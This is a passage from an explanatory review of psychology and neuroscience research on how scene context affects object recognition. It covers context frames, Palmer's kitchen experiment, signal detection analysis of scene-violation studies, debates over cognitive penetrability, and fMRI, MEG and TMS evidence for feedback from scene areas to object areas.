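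Eighteen graduate students viewed all 63 displays, with the order of the three types varying between students. None of them saw the complete figures until the end. Each display stayed on the screen until the student pressed a key, and students were told to do this only when they had recognised everything or given up. They then named the parts aloud. Because there was no time limit, any difficulty came from the drawings themselves rather than from brief viewing. Unlike people in many earlier experiments on context, the students also had no target object to find.

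An answer counted as correct if it matched the part's meaning in the complete figure. A student who called the glass of beer "ice cream" made an error, as did anyone who mistook one man's face for a brush, although Bar and Ullman accepted that some of these answers were reasonable interpretations of the part alone. An "error" was often a sensible interpretation of an ambiguous drawing, but not the one the cartoonist intended.

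Twelve of the pairs appeared both properly arranged and scrambled. The students' error rate was 29.7% on the proper arrangements and 49.0% on the scrambled ones. In the 48 cases where a student correctly named a pair in both arrangements, naming took an average of 2.57 seconds for the proper arrangement and 3.54 seconds for the scrambled one.

In 30 cases, the same student also correctly named both parts when they appeared alone. The table gives the average response times in those cases, and the error rates for the same drawings.

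| Display | Errors | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Key part alone | 6.9% | 1.36 s |
| Key and ambiguous parts, properly arranged | 24.8% | 2.18 s |
| Ambiguous part alone | 35.2% | 3.05 s |
| Key and ambiguous parts, scrambled | 36.9% | 3.58 s |

Students recognised a properly arranged pair almost a second faster than the ambiguous part alone, even though they had to identify two things instead of one. They made errors on the key part only 6.9% of the time, so context could have improved its recognition by at most seven percentage points.

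The error rates in the table suggest that the scrambled displays mostly failed to help students, rather than actively misleading them. If the two parts had no effect on each other, a student would name both correctly about 0.931 × 0.648, or 60%, of the time, and make errors on about 40% of displays. Students made 36.9% errors on the scrambled pairs, close to that figure, and 24.8% on the proper arrangements. This calculation is only approximate because it uses averages over different drawings. But it looks as if a hat in the wrong place did almost nothing to help students name the ambiguous part, and a hat in the right place removed more than a third of the expected errors.

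Bar and Ullman concluded that memory must store where objects normally are in relation to each other, as well as which objects occur together. They proposed that it contains "context frames", each holding a set of objects in a typical arrangement, such as a face, a hat and glasses. Recognising a hat activates the frames that include hats, which then create expectations about which other objects are present and about their position, size and orientation.

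In a second experiment, Bar and Ullman replaced the key part with another ambiguous part, keeping the positions from the original figure. Seven people each tried ten of these displays and made errors on 90% of them, compared with 31% on proper arrangements with a key part and 56% on scrambled ones. The correct answers, only about seven out of 70, took 6.65 seconds on average.

In an interactive activation network, two unclear parts can in principle help identify each other, as unclear letters in a word can. Bar and Ullman found no sign that people could use several ambiguous parts together to activate a frame. Their experiment was small and used parts that people had already found hard to identify, so it does not rule out that people can do this. But it shows that correct placement helps viewers little when they cannot identify any of the parts.

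The design probably makes the effect of context look smaller than it is, because every student saw the same parts several times. Someone who had seen a leg below a hat could remember the leg when it later appeared alone. Varying the order spread this memory effect over the conditions but did not remove it.

### Scenes shown before the object

The loaf that looks like a mailbox comes from an experiment by Stephen Palmer (1975). He showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, then briefly showed them a drawing of one object to identify. The scene was gone by the time the object appeared, so it could affect recognition only through what the students remembered and expected.

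After the kitchen scene, the object could be a loaf, which fits the scene, a mailbox, which doesn't fit but is shaped like a loaf, or a drum, which doesn't fit and doesn't look like anything in a kitchen. On other trials there was no scene. Palmer tested 71 students and excluded seven, including two who had forgotten their glasses. The other 64 each took part in all four conditions, with the scenes and objects in random order. Palmer accepted as correct different names for the same object and near misses such as "pencil" for a pen.

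The percentages below are those that ShortCutstv gives in a teaching sheet about the experiment. The last column converts them to odds.

| Scene before the object | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (kitchen, then loaf) | 83% | 4.9 to 1 |
| No scene | 63% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Inconsistent (kitchen, then drum) | 49% | 0.96 to 1 |
| Inconsistent look-alike (kitchen, then mailbox) | 40% | 0.67 to 1 |

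A consistent scene multiplied the odds of a correct answer by nearly three. An inconsistent scene divided them by 1.8 if the object did not look like anything in the scene, and by about 2.6 if it resembled something that belonged there. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of each effect. A kitchen makes a drum less probable, so a glimpse that would otherwise be enough to identify it may not be. A mailbox is also improbable in a kitchen, and it can be mistaken for the loaf, which fits both the kitchen and the glimpse. Morton's logogen model fitted Palmer's data well. Performance also depended strongly on the object, as it should if some drawings remain clear even at a glimpse.

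If the four conditions were equally common, a kitchen preceded an inconsistent object twice as often as a consistent one, so the best strategy was to ignore the scene. The scene still influenced the students, perhaps because they could not ignore it.

Palmer also asked students how confident they were. Their confidence depended on how closely the object they named resembled the one in the drawing, and the kind of scene made little difference. If confidence were the posterior probability of an answer, someone who had just seen a kitchen should be more confident that a loaf is a loaf than someone who had seen no scene. The students' ratings appear to reflect how well the image matched the answer more than how probable the answer was overall.

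The scene may have affected only the students' guesses. After seeing a kitchen, a student who had made out only a vague box with a rounded top could still have answered "loaf". *Object Identification in Context* (Henderson, 1992) raised this objection to related experiments in which people decide whether a given object was present in a scene.

### Expectation with nothing around the drawing

A vertical stroke just to the left of a shape like a 3 can be a badly written B or the number 13. Macmillan's textbook figure *A Context Effect on Perception* shows identical marks in a row of letters, where readers see a B, and in a row of numbers, where they see a 13. The neighbouring characters provide the context, as the Greek letters do for the ellipse with a line through it.

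The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leigh Minturn showed people a series of letters, a series of numbers or a mixture, and then the ambiguous figure by itself. People had to draw each figure as soon as they recognised it. After letters they tended to draw a B, and after numbers a 13. Drawing can reveal more than a spoken answer, because people who see a B may close the gap between the stroke and the curves, while those who see a 13 may leave it open. But according to Vaia's *Bruner and Minturn Study of Perceptual Set*, they ran no statistical tests. The experiment is good evidence of the direction of the effect but poor evidence of its size.

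Even the date can act as context. The duck-rabbit began as a joke in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* in October 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his well-known drawing on a version that *Harper's Weekly* printed the next month. Researchers now also use the duck-rabbit to test vision-language models. Brugger and Brugger (1993) showed people the same duck-rabbit, with the same background, on Easter Sunday and on a Sunday in October. According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, children were more likely to see a rabbit at Easter and a duck in October. Pictures of rabbits are more common at Easter, so a child who leans towards "rabbit" then is using a sensible prior, even though the drawing has no correct answer.

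Viewers can think of both interpretations of the B and the duck-rabbit without help, and context only influences which one they favor. Droodles are different because most people cannot think of any good interpretation. One that Bower and colleagues used shows an early bird that caught a very strong worm. Without the caption, viewers probably would not think of a worm, and they can look at the drawing for a long time and see only lines. After reading the caption, they can check how the lines fit it. A caption can therefore suggest a hypothesis the viewer had not considered, an effect that a simple calculation with prior odds leaves out.

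In the experiment, 18 students saw 28 droodles for ten seconds each, and half of the students heard an interpretation of each one. All the students then had ten minutes to sketch as many of the drawings as they could remember. Those who had heard the interpretations recalled 70% of the drawings, and the others recalled 51%. Bower and colleagues did not ask the others what they thought the drawings were, so some may have found their own interpretations, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

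A week later, the students had to pick out the original drawings from sets of three. One of the wrong versions had a small change that made it fit the caption better, and the other had a change of about the same size that made it fit worse. Students who had heard the captions chose correctly 92% of the time and those who hadn't 84%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the students who had heard the captions ranked the better-fitting version as much more similar to the original. On a scale from 1, most similar, to 3, least similar, its average rank was 2.17, compared with 2.76 for the other version. Among students without captions, the averages were 2.34 and 2.48. Hearing the captions had shifted students' memory of the lines towards what the lines were supposed to show.

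A second experiment used pairs of drawings, such as the rear of a pig disappearing into a fog bank and its nose coming out on the other side. Sixteen people studied 30 pairs, and half of the people heard a phrase connecting the drawings in each pair. When shown one drawing from each pair, those who had heard the phrases sketched its partner 73% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Bower and colleagues then shuffled the pairs and gave four more people a separate interpretation of each drawing, with no link between the two. These people recalled fewer than eight of the 30 partners. Knowing what each drawing showed did not help with this task unless people also knew how the two were related.

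### When surroundings make recognition worse

Palmer's kitchen made a drum harder to recognise because kitchens do not usually contain drums, but normal surroundings can also interfere. In *Contextual determinants of visual recognition with verbal and nonverbal stimuli*, Salthouse and Sterling (1978) drew eyes, ears, noses and mouths in two versions each. They showed 32 students one of these features for a fiftieth of a second, either alone or as part of a simple drawn face, and then asked which of two versions they had seen.

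Students chose correctly about 67% of the time when the feature appeared alone and about 52% when it appeared in a face, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, another 32 students saw the two options before the drawing as well as after it, so they knew what to look for. The face still lowered their accuracy. Other researchers had reported in 1976 that a face made some features easier to recognise and others harder. Salthouse and Sterling found only one difference in favour of the face, 1.5 percentage points for the nose.

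These results are consistent with Bar and Ullman's because the tasks required different information. A face makes it very probable that the shape in the middle is a nose, but doesn't indicate which of two noses it is. The students already knew they had seen a nose, so the face didn't help them choose, and it gave them more lines to take in during a very short glimpse. In Bar and Ullman's experiment, the students did not know whether a shape was a face or a brush, and a hat above it favoured the face. Context helps when it distinguishes between the interpretations that the image leaves open, but if it fits all of them equally well, it doesn't help and can make recognition harder.

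Salthouse and Sterling ran the same test with letters. The students saw each letter alone or in a four-letter word for 1/150 of a second. The options always made real words, such as "cane" and "sane", so students could not use the other three letters to choose between them. They were correct about 80% of the time in both cases, but were slightly more confident about letters in words. Salthouse and Sterling took this as evidence that a familiar word may make people readier to commit to an answer without helping them see the letter better.

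## Whether context changes what people see or only what they answer

Palmer's students may have named the loaf more often after seeing a kitchen only because the kitchen helped them guess. To find out whether context improves seeing or only answering, researchers need to measure how well people see independently of how ready they are to give a particular answer.

### Sensitivity and response bias

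Suppose an experimenter flashes 200 pictures of streets, half of which contain a fire hydrant, and asks after each one whether there was a hydrant. A "yes" is a hit if there was a hydrant and a false alarm if there wasn't. One viewer says "yes" at the slightest hint of a hydrant, and gets 84 hits and 50 false alarms. A more cautious viewer gets 50 hits and 16 false alarms. If the experimenter counts only hits, the first viewer seems much better, but both viewers answered 134 of the 200 trials correctly.

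Signal detection theory separates a viewer's ability from their readiness to say "yes". It assumes that each glimpse gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a hydrant, and that this amount varies randomly from trial to trial in a bell curve. The curve is centred on a higher value when there is a hydrant. The viewer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

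d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. For the first viewer, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ is about 1. For the cautious viewer, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, so d′ is again about 1. The two viewers are equally good at telling whether there is a hydrant, but they have opposite response biases. Someone who could not tell at all would have a d′ of 0.

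A viewer's prior expectation affects the threshold, because somebody who expects a hydrant needs less evidence to conclude that there is one. For a viewer with a d′ of 1, the first viewer's low threshold gives the most correct answers if pictures with a hydrant are about 1.65 times as common as pictures without one. A response bias is therefore not necessarily a mistake. If context changes only the prior, as in the simplest use of Bayes' rule, it should move the threshold and leave d′ the same.

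### Objects that break the rules of a scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, measured how well 96 students detected objects in 247 line-drawn scenes. Each trial began with the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". A scene then appeared for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to shift their gaze. A mask of random lines replaced it, with a dot where one of the objects had been. Students had to say whether that object was the one named, which it was on half the trials.

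In some scenes, the object at the dot broke one or more of five rules. Students missed 24.9% of the objects that broke no rules and 45.0% of those that broke at least one. As the number of broken rules rose from zero to three, d′ fell from 1.62 to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54. The table shows d′ for objects that broke a single rule. Biederman and colleagues adjusted these figures for differences in the objects' size, their distance from the centre of gaze and how much surrounding lines obscured them.

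| Rule broken | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | A building behind the hydrant shows through it | 1.77 |
| Probability | Hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | Hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | Hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street | 1.05 |
| Size | Hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

Interposition was the only violation that did not impair detection. Students were worse at detecting a hydrant on a mailbox than one in a kitchen, so their performance depended on more than which objects normally occur in a type of scene. Scenes with an out-of-place object also contained ordinary "bystanders", such as a hydrant on the pavement below a giant floating sofa. Students detected bystanders as well as they detected objects in normal scenes. They probably still recognised the street, and the mismatch affected only the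 sofa.

In a second experiment, 48 students knew in advance which object to judge and where it would be, and had to say whether it broke any of the rules. They noticed 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of normal objects. A glimpse of 150 milliseconds was therefore enough to work out how an object related to its scene, which means that students in the first experiment could have used the scene to guess.

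Biederman and colleagues considered whether students said "no" whenever the object at the dot looked out of place. That would have led to fewer false alarms for such objects as well as fewer hits, but the students' false alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points higher for out-of-place objects.

### Hollingworth and Henderson's objection

The psychologists Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, pointed to a bias that this answer does not cover, because it comes from the name rather than the object at the dot. A student who reads "fire hydrant", recognises a kitchen and makes out little else will probably say "no", because kitchens do not contain hydrants. After an equally poor glimpse of a street, the student is more likely to say "yes". The 1982 results contained evidence of this bias, since students gave fewer false alarms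 when the name was improbable for the scene. Biederman and colleagues accepted that guessing could explain this.

To measure sensitivity to hydrants in kitchens, an experimenter therefore has to compare hits and false alarms for the name "hydrant" in kitchens. Biederman and colleagues used improbable names on 30% of the trials where the correct answer was "no", whether or not the object at the dot was out of place, and averaged the false alarms for probable and improbable names. Davenport (2005) explains in *Context in Object and Scene Perception* that this made sensitivity look too high for consistent objects and too low for inconsistent ones.

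The two viewers above can show the size of the error. Suppose students have a d′ of 1 everywhere, but respond to "hydrant" like the first viewer in streets and like the cautious one in kitchens. If probable and improbable names come up equally often, the average false alarm rate is 33%, and z(0.33) is −0.44.

| Setting | Hits | False alarms | d′ with separate false alarms | d′ with averaged false alarms |
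|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Kitchen | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.44 |

The averaging creates a large difference in sensitivity where there is none.

Hollingworth and Henderson ran four experiments. In the first, they repeated the 1982 procedure, and consistent objects again had an advantage when they averaged the false alarms. The advantage disappeared when they calculated separate false alarm rates for names that fitted the scene and names that did not. In the second, they changed the procedure to control for the bias, and again consistent objects had no advantage. In the third, they gave the name after the scene instead of before it, and people detected inconsistent objects better than consistent ones. In the fourth, they replaced the yes/no question with a choice between two objects, which either both fitted the scene or both didn't. People who had seen a farm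 might have to choose between a chicken and a pig, so knowing that it was a farm would not help. Participants did equally well with consistent and inconsistent objects.

Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects without using their knowledge of scenes, and that context affects only their later reasoning about what they saw. But Bayes' rule predicts the same result in the two-choice experiment if context changes only the prior. If chickens and pigs are about equally common on farms, the prior odds are close to 1 to 1, and people have to rely on the image. The experiment is good evidence that a scene does not make the image of an object much clearer, but not that people ignore the scene when deciding between a loaf and a mailbox.

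The objection is also weaker for some of the rules than for others. "Fire hydrant" is a likely name in a street scene, so a bias against improbable names does not explain why students missed hydrants on top of mailboxes. Hollingworth and Henderson also controlled for hints from the dot's position, since mid-air is an unlikely place for a hydrant. However, if the students in 1982 had relied on such hints, they should have given fewer false alarms when the dot marked a floating object than when it marked a normal one, but the rate was 16% for both.

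Davenport makes other criticisms of the four experiments. People saw the same objects and scenes many times, which may have weakened the effect of context. Whenever a scene contained an inconsistent object, the experimenters asked about that object, so anyone who spotted a sofa in a street could prepare for the question. This may help to explain the advantage for inconsistent objects. Another possible reason is that, as Biederman and colleagues noted, out-of-place objects are hard to see at first but hold people's interest once seen.

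### Naming objects in photographs

Davenport and Mary Potter tried to avoid the bias by not suggesting any names. They showed 12 people 28 colour photographs for 80 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and asked them to type the name of the main object. In half the photographs, the object belonged in the scene, like a sofa in a living room or a zebra on the African plains. In the rest, Davenport and Potter had swapped objects between scenes, putting the zebra in the living room, for example. Nobody saw an object or a background twice.

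People named 82% of the objects that belonged in their scene and 68% of those that did not. When another 12 people named the background, they were right 70% of the time if the object belonged there and 54% if it did not. Objects and backgrounds therefore affect how well people name each other, as they would in an interactive activation network.

A person who saw only the living room might still guess "sofa". To correct for such guesses, Davenport and Potter subtracted one correct answer from a person's score for consistent objects if that person typed "sofa" when the photograph showed a zebra in the living room. This happened once in 168 inconsistent trials in the main experiment.

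In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) repeated the experiment with the same photographs and 12 people who answered in Italian. Five raters scored the answers without seeing the backgrounds. The difference was larger than in the original, but part of it could have come from matching colours, such as those of a priest's robes and the church wall. The researchers therefore made a new set of grey photographs in which the consistent and inconsistent objects had similar shapes, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. With these, the effect was smaller but still clear.

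They also tested whether the background mattered only because people searched it for the object. In two more experiments, they marked the object's location on some trials, either with a small cross before the photograph appeared or with a red rectangle around the object. The background had an effect whether or not people knew where to look.

| Experiment | Consistent objects named | Inconsistent objects named |
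|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Potter, colour photographs | 82% | 68% |
| Munneke and colleagues, same photographs | 77.4% | 56.0% |
| Munneke and colleagues, grey photographs, matched shapes | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| Munneke and colleagues, location sometimes marked, two experiments combined | 54.3% | 47.6% |

### Whether naming escapes the objection

People in these experiments named the object themselves instead of accepting or rejecting a name they were given, so the scene could not bias their answers in the way that Hollingworth and Henderson found. They may still have combined a partial view of the object with the scene to work out what it was, which psychologists call sophisticated guessing. Someone who makes out a pinkish animal on a farm may reason that it is probably a pig, but would have less reason to guess that in a living room.

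The correction for guessing would catch few guesses from partial views. A person who glimpsed a zebra's legs and stripes would not type "sofa", even if they were guessing. People made few of these errors, so they rarely guessed from the scene alone, but they may still have guessed often from partial views. In the grey photographs, the matched shapes may even have made such guesses easier. A person who saw only that the object was a lamp could have used the street or living room to choose the exact name. Naming also gives no false alarm rate, so researchers cannot use it to calculate d′.

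Davenport tested for sophisticated guessing by separating the object from the scene. Sixteen people saw the object on a mottled background and the scene by itself, in either order, with a half-second blank screen between them. Each appeared for 80 milliseconds and was followed by a mask. If people were reasoning about the object after the picture had gone, the scene should still have helped. They named 64% of the objects correctly with a consistent scene and 63% with an inconsistent one. When another 16 people saw the objects and scenes together in one picture, the effect of context returned.

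This is evidence against deliberate guessing, but it isn't strong. Palmer's students did benefit from seeing a scene before the object, but they had three seconds to study it. Davenport's participants had much less time and may have treated the two pictures as unrelated, which would have given them no reason to use the scene in their guesses. Davenport's preferred explanation is that the visual system favours the more probable interpretation without the viewer noticing, so on a farm it needs less evidence to identify a pig than an igloo. This "unconscious inference" and sophisticated guessing both use the scene as a prior, so they predict much the same answers.

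### Whether the right scene helps or the wrong scene hurts

People may name consistent objects more accurately than inconsistent ones because consistent scenes help, because inconsistent scenes hurt, or both. Researchers need a neutral condition to tell these apart, and a fair one is hard to design. Davenport and Potter's participants named 91% of the objects that appeared alone on white, more than in either kind of scene. All scenes may make objects harder to recognize, but an object on white also has an unusually clear outline, which could also explain the result. People named backgrounds about as well without an object (68%) as with a consistent one (70%), and did worse only when the object was inconsistent.

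Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, placed small photographs of objects, such as a perfume bottle or a pinecone, on a scene such as a bathroom, on a close-up of a material found there, such as tiles, or, as the neutral condition, on a scrambled version of the material that kept only its colours. People named consistent objects better than inconsistent ones on scenes (p = 0.003). The difference on materials was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and there was no difference on the scrambled versions.

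Compared with the scrambled pictures, an unsuitable scene roughly halved the odds of naming an object correctly. People also did slightly worse with a suitable scene, though this could be chance (p = 0.071). An earlier experiment by the same group had found that suitable scenes helped and unsuitable ones harmed. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* describes a similar test with textures that preserved a scene's overall statistics but not its objects or layout. The texture of a suitable scene gave no reliable advantage either.

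Materials may still have a weak effect. In a second experiment, Lauer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that objects on unsuitable materials produced about as strong a response as objects in unsuitable scenes.

Markov and Võ asked people how open a laptop was, or how full a glass was, rather than what the object was. They showed a scene that either suited the object or did not, then briefly showed the object in it, then a mask. People then adjusted a picture of the same object on a 20-step scale to match what they had seen. An office makes a laptop more likely but gives little indication of how open it is. So if the scene affects people's accuracy, the effect is hard to explain as a guess about what the object was.

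The neutral condition was two scenes, one suitable and one unsuitable, laid over each other. Across the 116 people in the combined analysis, an unsuitable scene made errors about 9% larger than in the neutral condition (p < 0.001), and a suitable scene made no difference (p = 0.94). The type of scene accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in errors, and a first experiment with 20 people found no significant effect in its main analysis. In the second experiment, the effect was clearer before people had seen the objects several times, which supports Davenport's complaint about repetition in Hollingworth and Henderson's work.

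People also made smaller errors on trials where they rated the object as suiting the scene better. Markov and Võ take this as evidence that suitable scenes do help, and that people's own associations matter more than the experimenter's categories. But people gave these ratings after adjusting the object, so someone who had seen it poorly may have rated it as less suitable for that reason.

### Whether knowledge changes perception itself

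The argument about scenes is part of a wider dispute over whether what people know, want or expect can change what they see. Philosophers and psychologists call this possibility "cognitive penetrability". The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argue that perception works independently of such knowledge. Lupyan (2017), in *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, argues that knowledge routinely affects perception, partly through attention.

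Firestone and Scholl accept that people see different things when they attend to different things. They compare this to closing one's eyes or turning off the lights. A person who wants to see darkness can do either, but this changes only the input to the visual system, which may still process that input in the same way.

Lupyan accepts the comparison with eye movements for attention to a place. A person who attends to the left sees everything there better, whether they are looking for cars or for pedestrians. But people can also attend to a category of object. If attending to cars makes people better at seeing cars specifically, the improvement depends on knowing what cars look like, and such attention is not much like moving one's eyes.

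The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an objection similar to the one about closing the eyes. He imagined someone who claimed to control their heart rate by thought but did it by touching their toes a hundred times. Lupyan replies with an experiment in which a fake painkiller reduced both pain and heart rate, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids cancelled the effect. The belief still lowered the heart rate, because it acted through the opioids. In Lupyan's view, knowledge affects perception through attention in the same way, so researchers who exclude the effects of attention exclude what they want to study.

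The dispute partly depends on where perception ends and judgement begins, which experiments cannot settle. But some results fit one side better than the other. Firestone and Scholl's position readily explains why scenes did not help people choose between a chicken and a pig. It can also explain the naming results, if people guessed the object from a partial view. It explains the laptop results less easily, since people had little to guess from. A defender could say that a strange scene draws attention away from the object. Munneke and colleagues' finding that scenes affected naming even when people knew where to attend counts somewhat against this. However, nobody has repeated that test with the laptops.

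Lupyan's position easily explains the naming and laptop results. But if knowledge of scenes routinely changed how well people see the objects in them, the laptop effect should probably have been larger, and people should have found it easier to tell the chicken from the pig on a farm than in a street. The evidence best fits the view that scenes strongly affect what people take an object to be, with little if any effect on how much detail they see.

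### What this means for a recognition program

Engineers do not need to decide what counts as perception, but the difference between bias and sensitivity still matters to them, because a program can become much more accurate by using context without getting any better at analysing the object's image. Suppose a program must decide whether photographs contain a hydrant. Half the photographs show streets, 80% of which contain hydrants, and half show kitchens, 5% of which do. If the program has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and uses the best single threshold for all the photographs, it will be right about 70% of the time. If it uses the best threshold for each setting, it will be right about 88% of the time, although its d′ within each setting is still 1. But it will then detect fewer than one in a hundred of the hydrants in kitchens.

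Some context can improve sensitivity. A nearby car shows how large a hydrant is, which helps to distinguish a real one from a toy. To get this benefit, an engineer has to let the surroundings affect how the program interprets the hydrant's image. If context only changes the prior, the engineer can apply that prior after the program has interpreted the image, and adjust or remove it when the program moves to a new place.

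To find out whether context helps a program recognise objects or only changes its answers, the engineer should measure its false alarms separately for labels that suit the scene and labels that do not. Averaging them would repeat the mistake in the 1982 experiment, and could make a program that is only more likely to answer "hydrant" in streets seem better at recognising hydrants there.

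## Brain recordings and stimulation

People give their answers at the end of recognition, so the answers are only indirect evidence of when a scene has its effect. If a scene changes how the brain analyses an object, and not just which answer people choose, the brain areas that analyse objects should respond differently to a blurred ship when the sea is around it. Disrupting that response should also make people worse at recognising the ship. Researchers have tested both predictions.

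### What the methods can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but Wardle and Baker note that a typical measurement takes about two seconds, much longer than people take to recognise an object. An fMRI study can therefore show that an area responded differently to the ship, but not whether the difference arose before or after the person recognised the ship.

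Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that this activity produces. Both track the brain's response millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly. Combining them with fMRI is difficult because the methods can give different results for the same pictures. Wardle and Baker describe two studies that used identical pictures, including different kinds of objects with similar shapes, such as a snake and a rope. The fMRI patterns reflected the objects' categories more, and the MEG patterns reflected their appearance more.

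Researchers often analyse these recordings by pattern decoding. They train a program to distinguish, for example, activity recorded while people look at animals from activity recorded while they look at vehicles, then test it on new recordings. If the program is right more often than chance, the activity contains information about the category, though the brain may not use that information. The program can also succeed by detecting something that tends to accompany the category, just as an image classifier can identify boats by the water.

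Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can show whether a brain area contributes to a task. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disrupts the cells beneath it. If people make more errors when the pulse reaches an area at a certain moment, the area was probably contributing then. Rutkowska (2025) explains in *Scene–object interactions in naturalistic vision* that the method reaches only areas near the surface of the brain. Its effect also varies from person to person.

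### Blurred objects in sharp scenes

Several areas towards the back of the brain respond more to some kinds of picture than others. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones, and responds to line drawings as well as photographs. The occipital place area (OPA) and the parahippocampal place area respond more to scenes. In earlier TMS experiments, stimulating the OPA made people worse at recognising scenes but not isolated objects, and stimulating the LOC made them worse at recognising isolated objects but not scenes.

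In 2017, Talia Brandman and Marius Peelen tested whether the two kinds of area interact. They took 60 outdoor photographs, half with an animal or person and half with a vehicle, and coarsely pixelated the object, leaving the rest sharp. They removed anything that would give the object away, such as traffic signs. They made three versions of each photograph: the pixelated object in its scene, the pixelated object on plain grey, and the scene without the object. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021) report in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* that, in a test with nine categories, people identified more than 70% of the pixelated objects in their scenes and 37% of those on grey.

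Brandman and Peelen trained their decoding program to distinguish living things from vehicles, using only brain activity evoked by large, clear objects on white backgrounds. They then tested it on the activity evoked by the three versions. Since it had never been trained on scenes, it could succeed only if this activity resembled the activity evoked by clear objects.

The fMRI results came from 19 people. In the LOC and a neighbouring part of the object-selective cortex, the program identified the category of a blurred object much better when the object was in its scene. When the scene appeared without the object, the program did no better than chance.

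The researchers also compared the result with the sum of the two separate responses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program is right 53% of the time for the blurred object alone and 50% of the time, which is chance, for the scene alone. If the brain responded to object and scene independently, the two together should give about 53%. In the object areas, the actual accuracy was reliably higher than the sum, so the scene must have changed the response to the object. In the scene areas, accuracy was not reliably higher.

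People whose scene areas responded more strongly to the complete pictures also tended to show a larger gain in their object areas. One would expect this if the scene areas send information to the object areas, but it could also happen if some people were just paying more attention.

The MEG experiment measured the timing in 25 other people. Information about the category of clear objects peaked 180 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. For blurred objects in scenes, Wischnewski and Peelen report two peaks, at 160 to 180 and 280 to 300 milliseconds, and the scene made a reliable difference only at the second. The gain exceeded the sum of the separate responses at 320 to 340 milliseconds. The scene therefore helped more than 100 milliseconds after the brain would normally have categorised a clear object.

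Brandman and Peelen concluded that information passes through the scene areas first and then feeds back to the object areas. But a late change in the object areas could also result from recognition. A person who has worked out that a blur is a ship may picture a ship, and mental images produce activity in some of the same areas.

### Disrupting each area at different times

Wischnewski and Peelen used TMS to test whether the late activity contributes to recognition. They stimulated the LOC, the OPA or the early visual cortex, which is the first part of the cortex to process input from the eyes. Each group of 24 people received stimulation to only one area. In each trial, a picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, and people then chose one of eight categories, such as bird, car or ship, with no time limit. The coil delivered two pulses, 40 milliseconds apart, at one of three times after the picture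 appeared.

The pictures showed either a clear object on grey or a blurred object in its scene. The researchers did not use blurred objects on grey because people recognise so few of them that the effects of stimulation would have been hard to compare. People were right about 76% of the time with the clear objects and 77% with the blurred ones, so difficulty alone could not explain a difference in the effect of TMS. The table shows when stimulation reduced accuracy.

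| Area stimulated | Clear object alone | Blurred object in its scene |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 60–100 and 160–200 ms | 60–100 ms |
| OPA (scenes) | No effect | 160–200 ms |
| LOC (objects) | 160–200 ms | 160–200 ms, and more strongly at 260–300 ms |

Stimulating the OPA impaired recognition only of objects that people had to recognise from context. Stimulating the LOC at 260 to 300 milliseconds did not harm recognition of clear objects, which suggests that the LOC had finished contributing to recognising them by then. Stimulation at that time did the most harm to recognition of blurred objects. Willems and Peelen had already argued from the 2017 recordings that there is a context-based route to recognition alongside the usual one. The TMS results are causal evidence for this route, since the OPA and later LOC effects were specific to context-based recognition.

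These results also count against the theory that the brain analyses object and scene separately and combines the results elsewhere. On that theory, the LOC should finish processing a blurred object at about the same time as a clear one, and the scene should have its effect in some other area. When reviewers asked which result best distinguishes the theories, Wischnewski and Peelen pointed to the late effect in the LOC.

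The evidence has some limits. The experiment had no trials without stimulation, so it could only compare pulses at different times. The evidence for a difference between the middle and late times in the LOC was also modest (p = 0.034), although the overall difference in timing between blurred and clear objects was much more reliable (p < 0.001). The researchers put people in the LOC group only if stimulating the LOC had impaired their object recognition in an earlier session. This made an effect on clear objects almost certain, but the screening used a longer train of pulses, so it could not have determined when the effect would occur.

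### Imagery, guessing, blur and attention

The TMS results are good evidence against the objection about mental imagery. If people recognised the ship first and pictured it afterwards, disrupting the picture should not have made them choose the wrong category. However, a person who sees the sea might picture a ship before answering and compare it with the blur, which would be hard to distinguish from the feedback that Wischnewski and Peelen propose.

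Guessing is harder to rule out. One reviewer pointed out that people who saw only the scene, with the object removed, still chose the right category 40% to 50% of the time, when chance was 12.5%. The scene could have narrowed the options without changing how the brain processed the object. The same dispute arises over response bias in the behavioural experiments. The reviewer suggested covering the object with a plain circle, which would show only its size. Wischnewski and Peelen did not run this test, but they pointed to the 2017 experiment, in which the scene changed activity in object areas by more than the scene's own contribution.

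That response shows that the scene affects the object areas, but not that the scene makes the object's details clearer. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) may just be where the brain combines the prior from the scene with the evidence from the image, which would shift its activity from representing "something long and grey" towards representing "ship".

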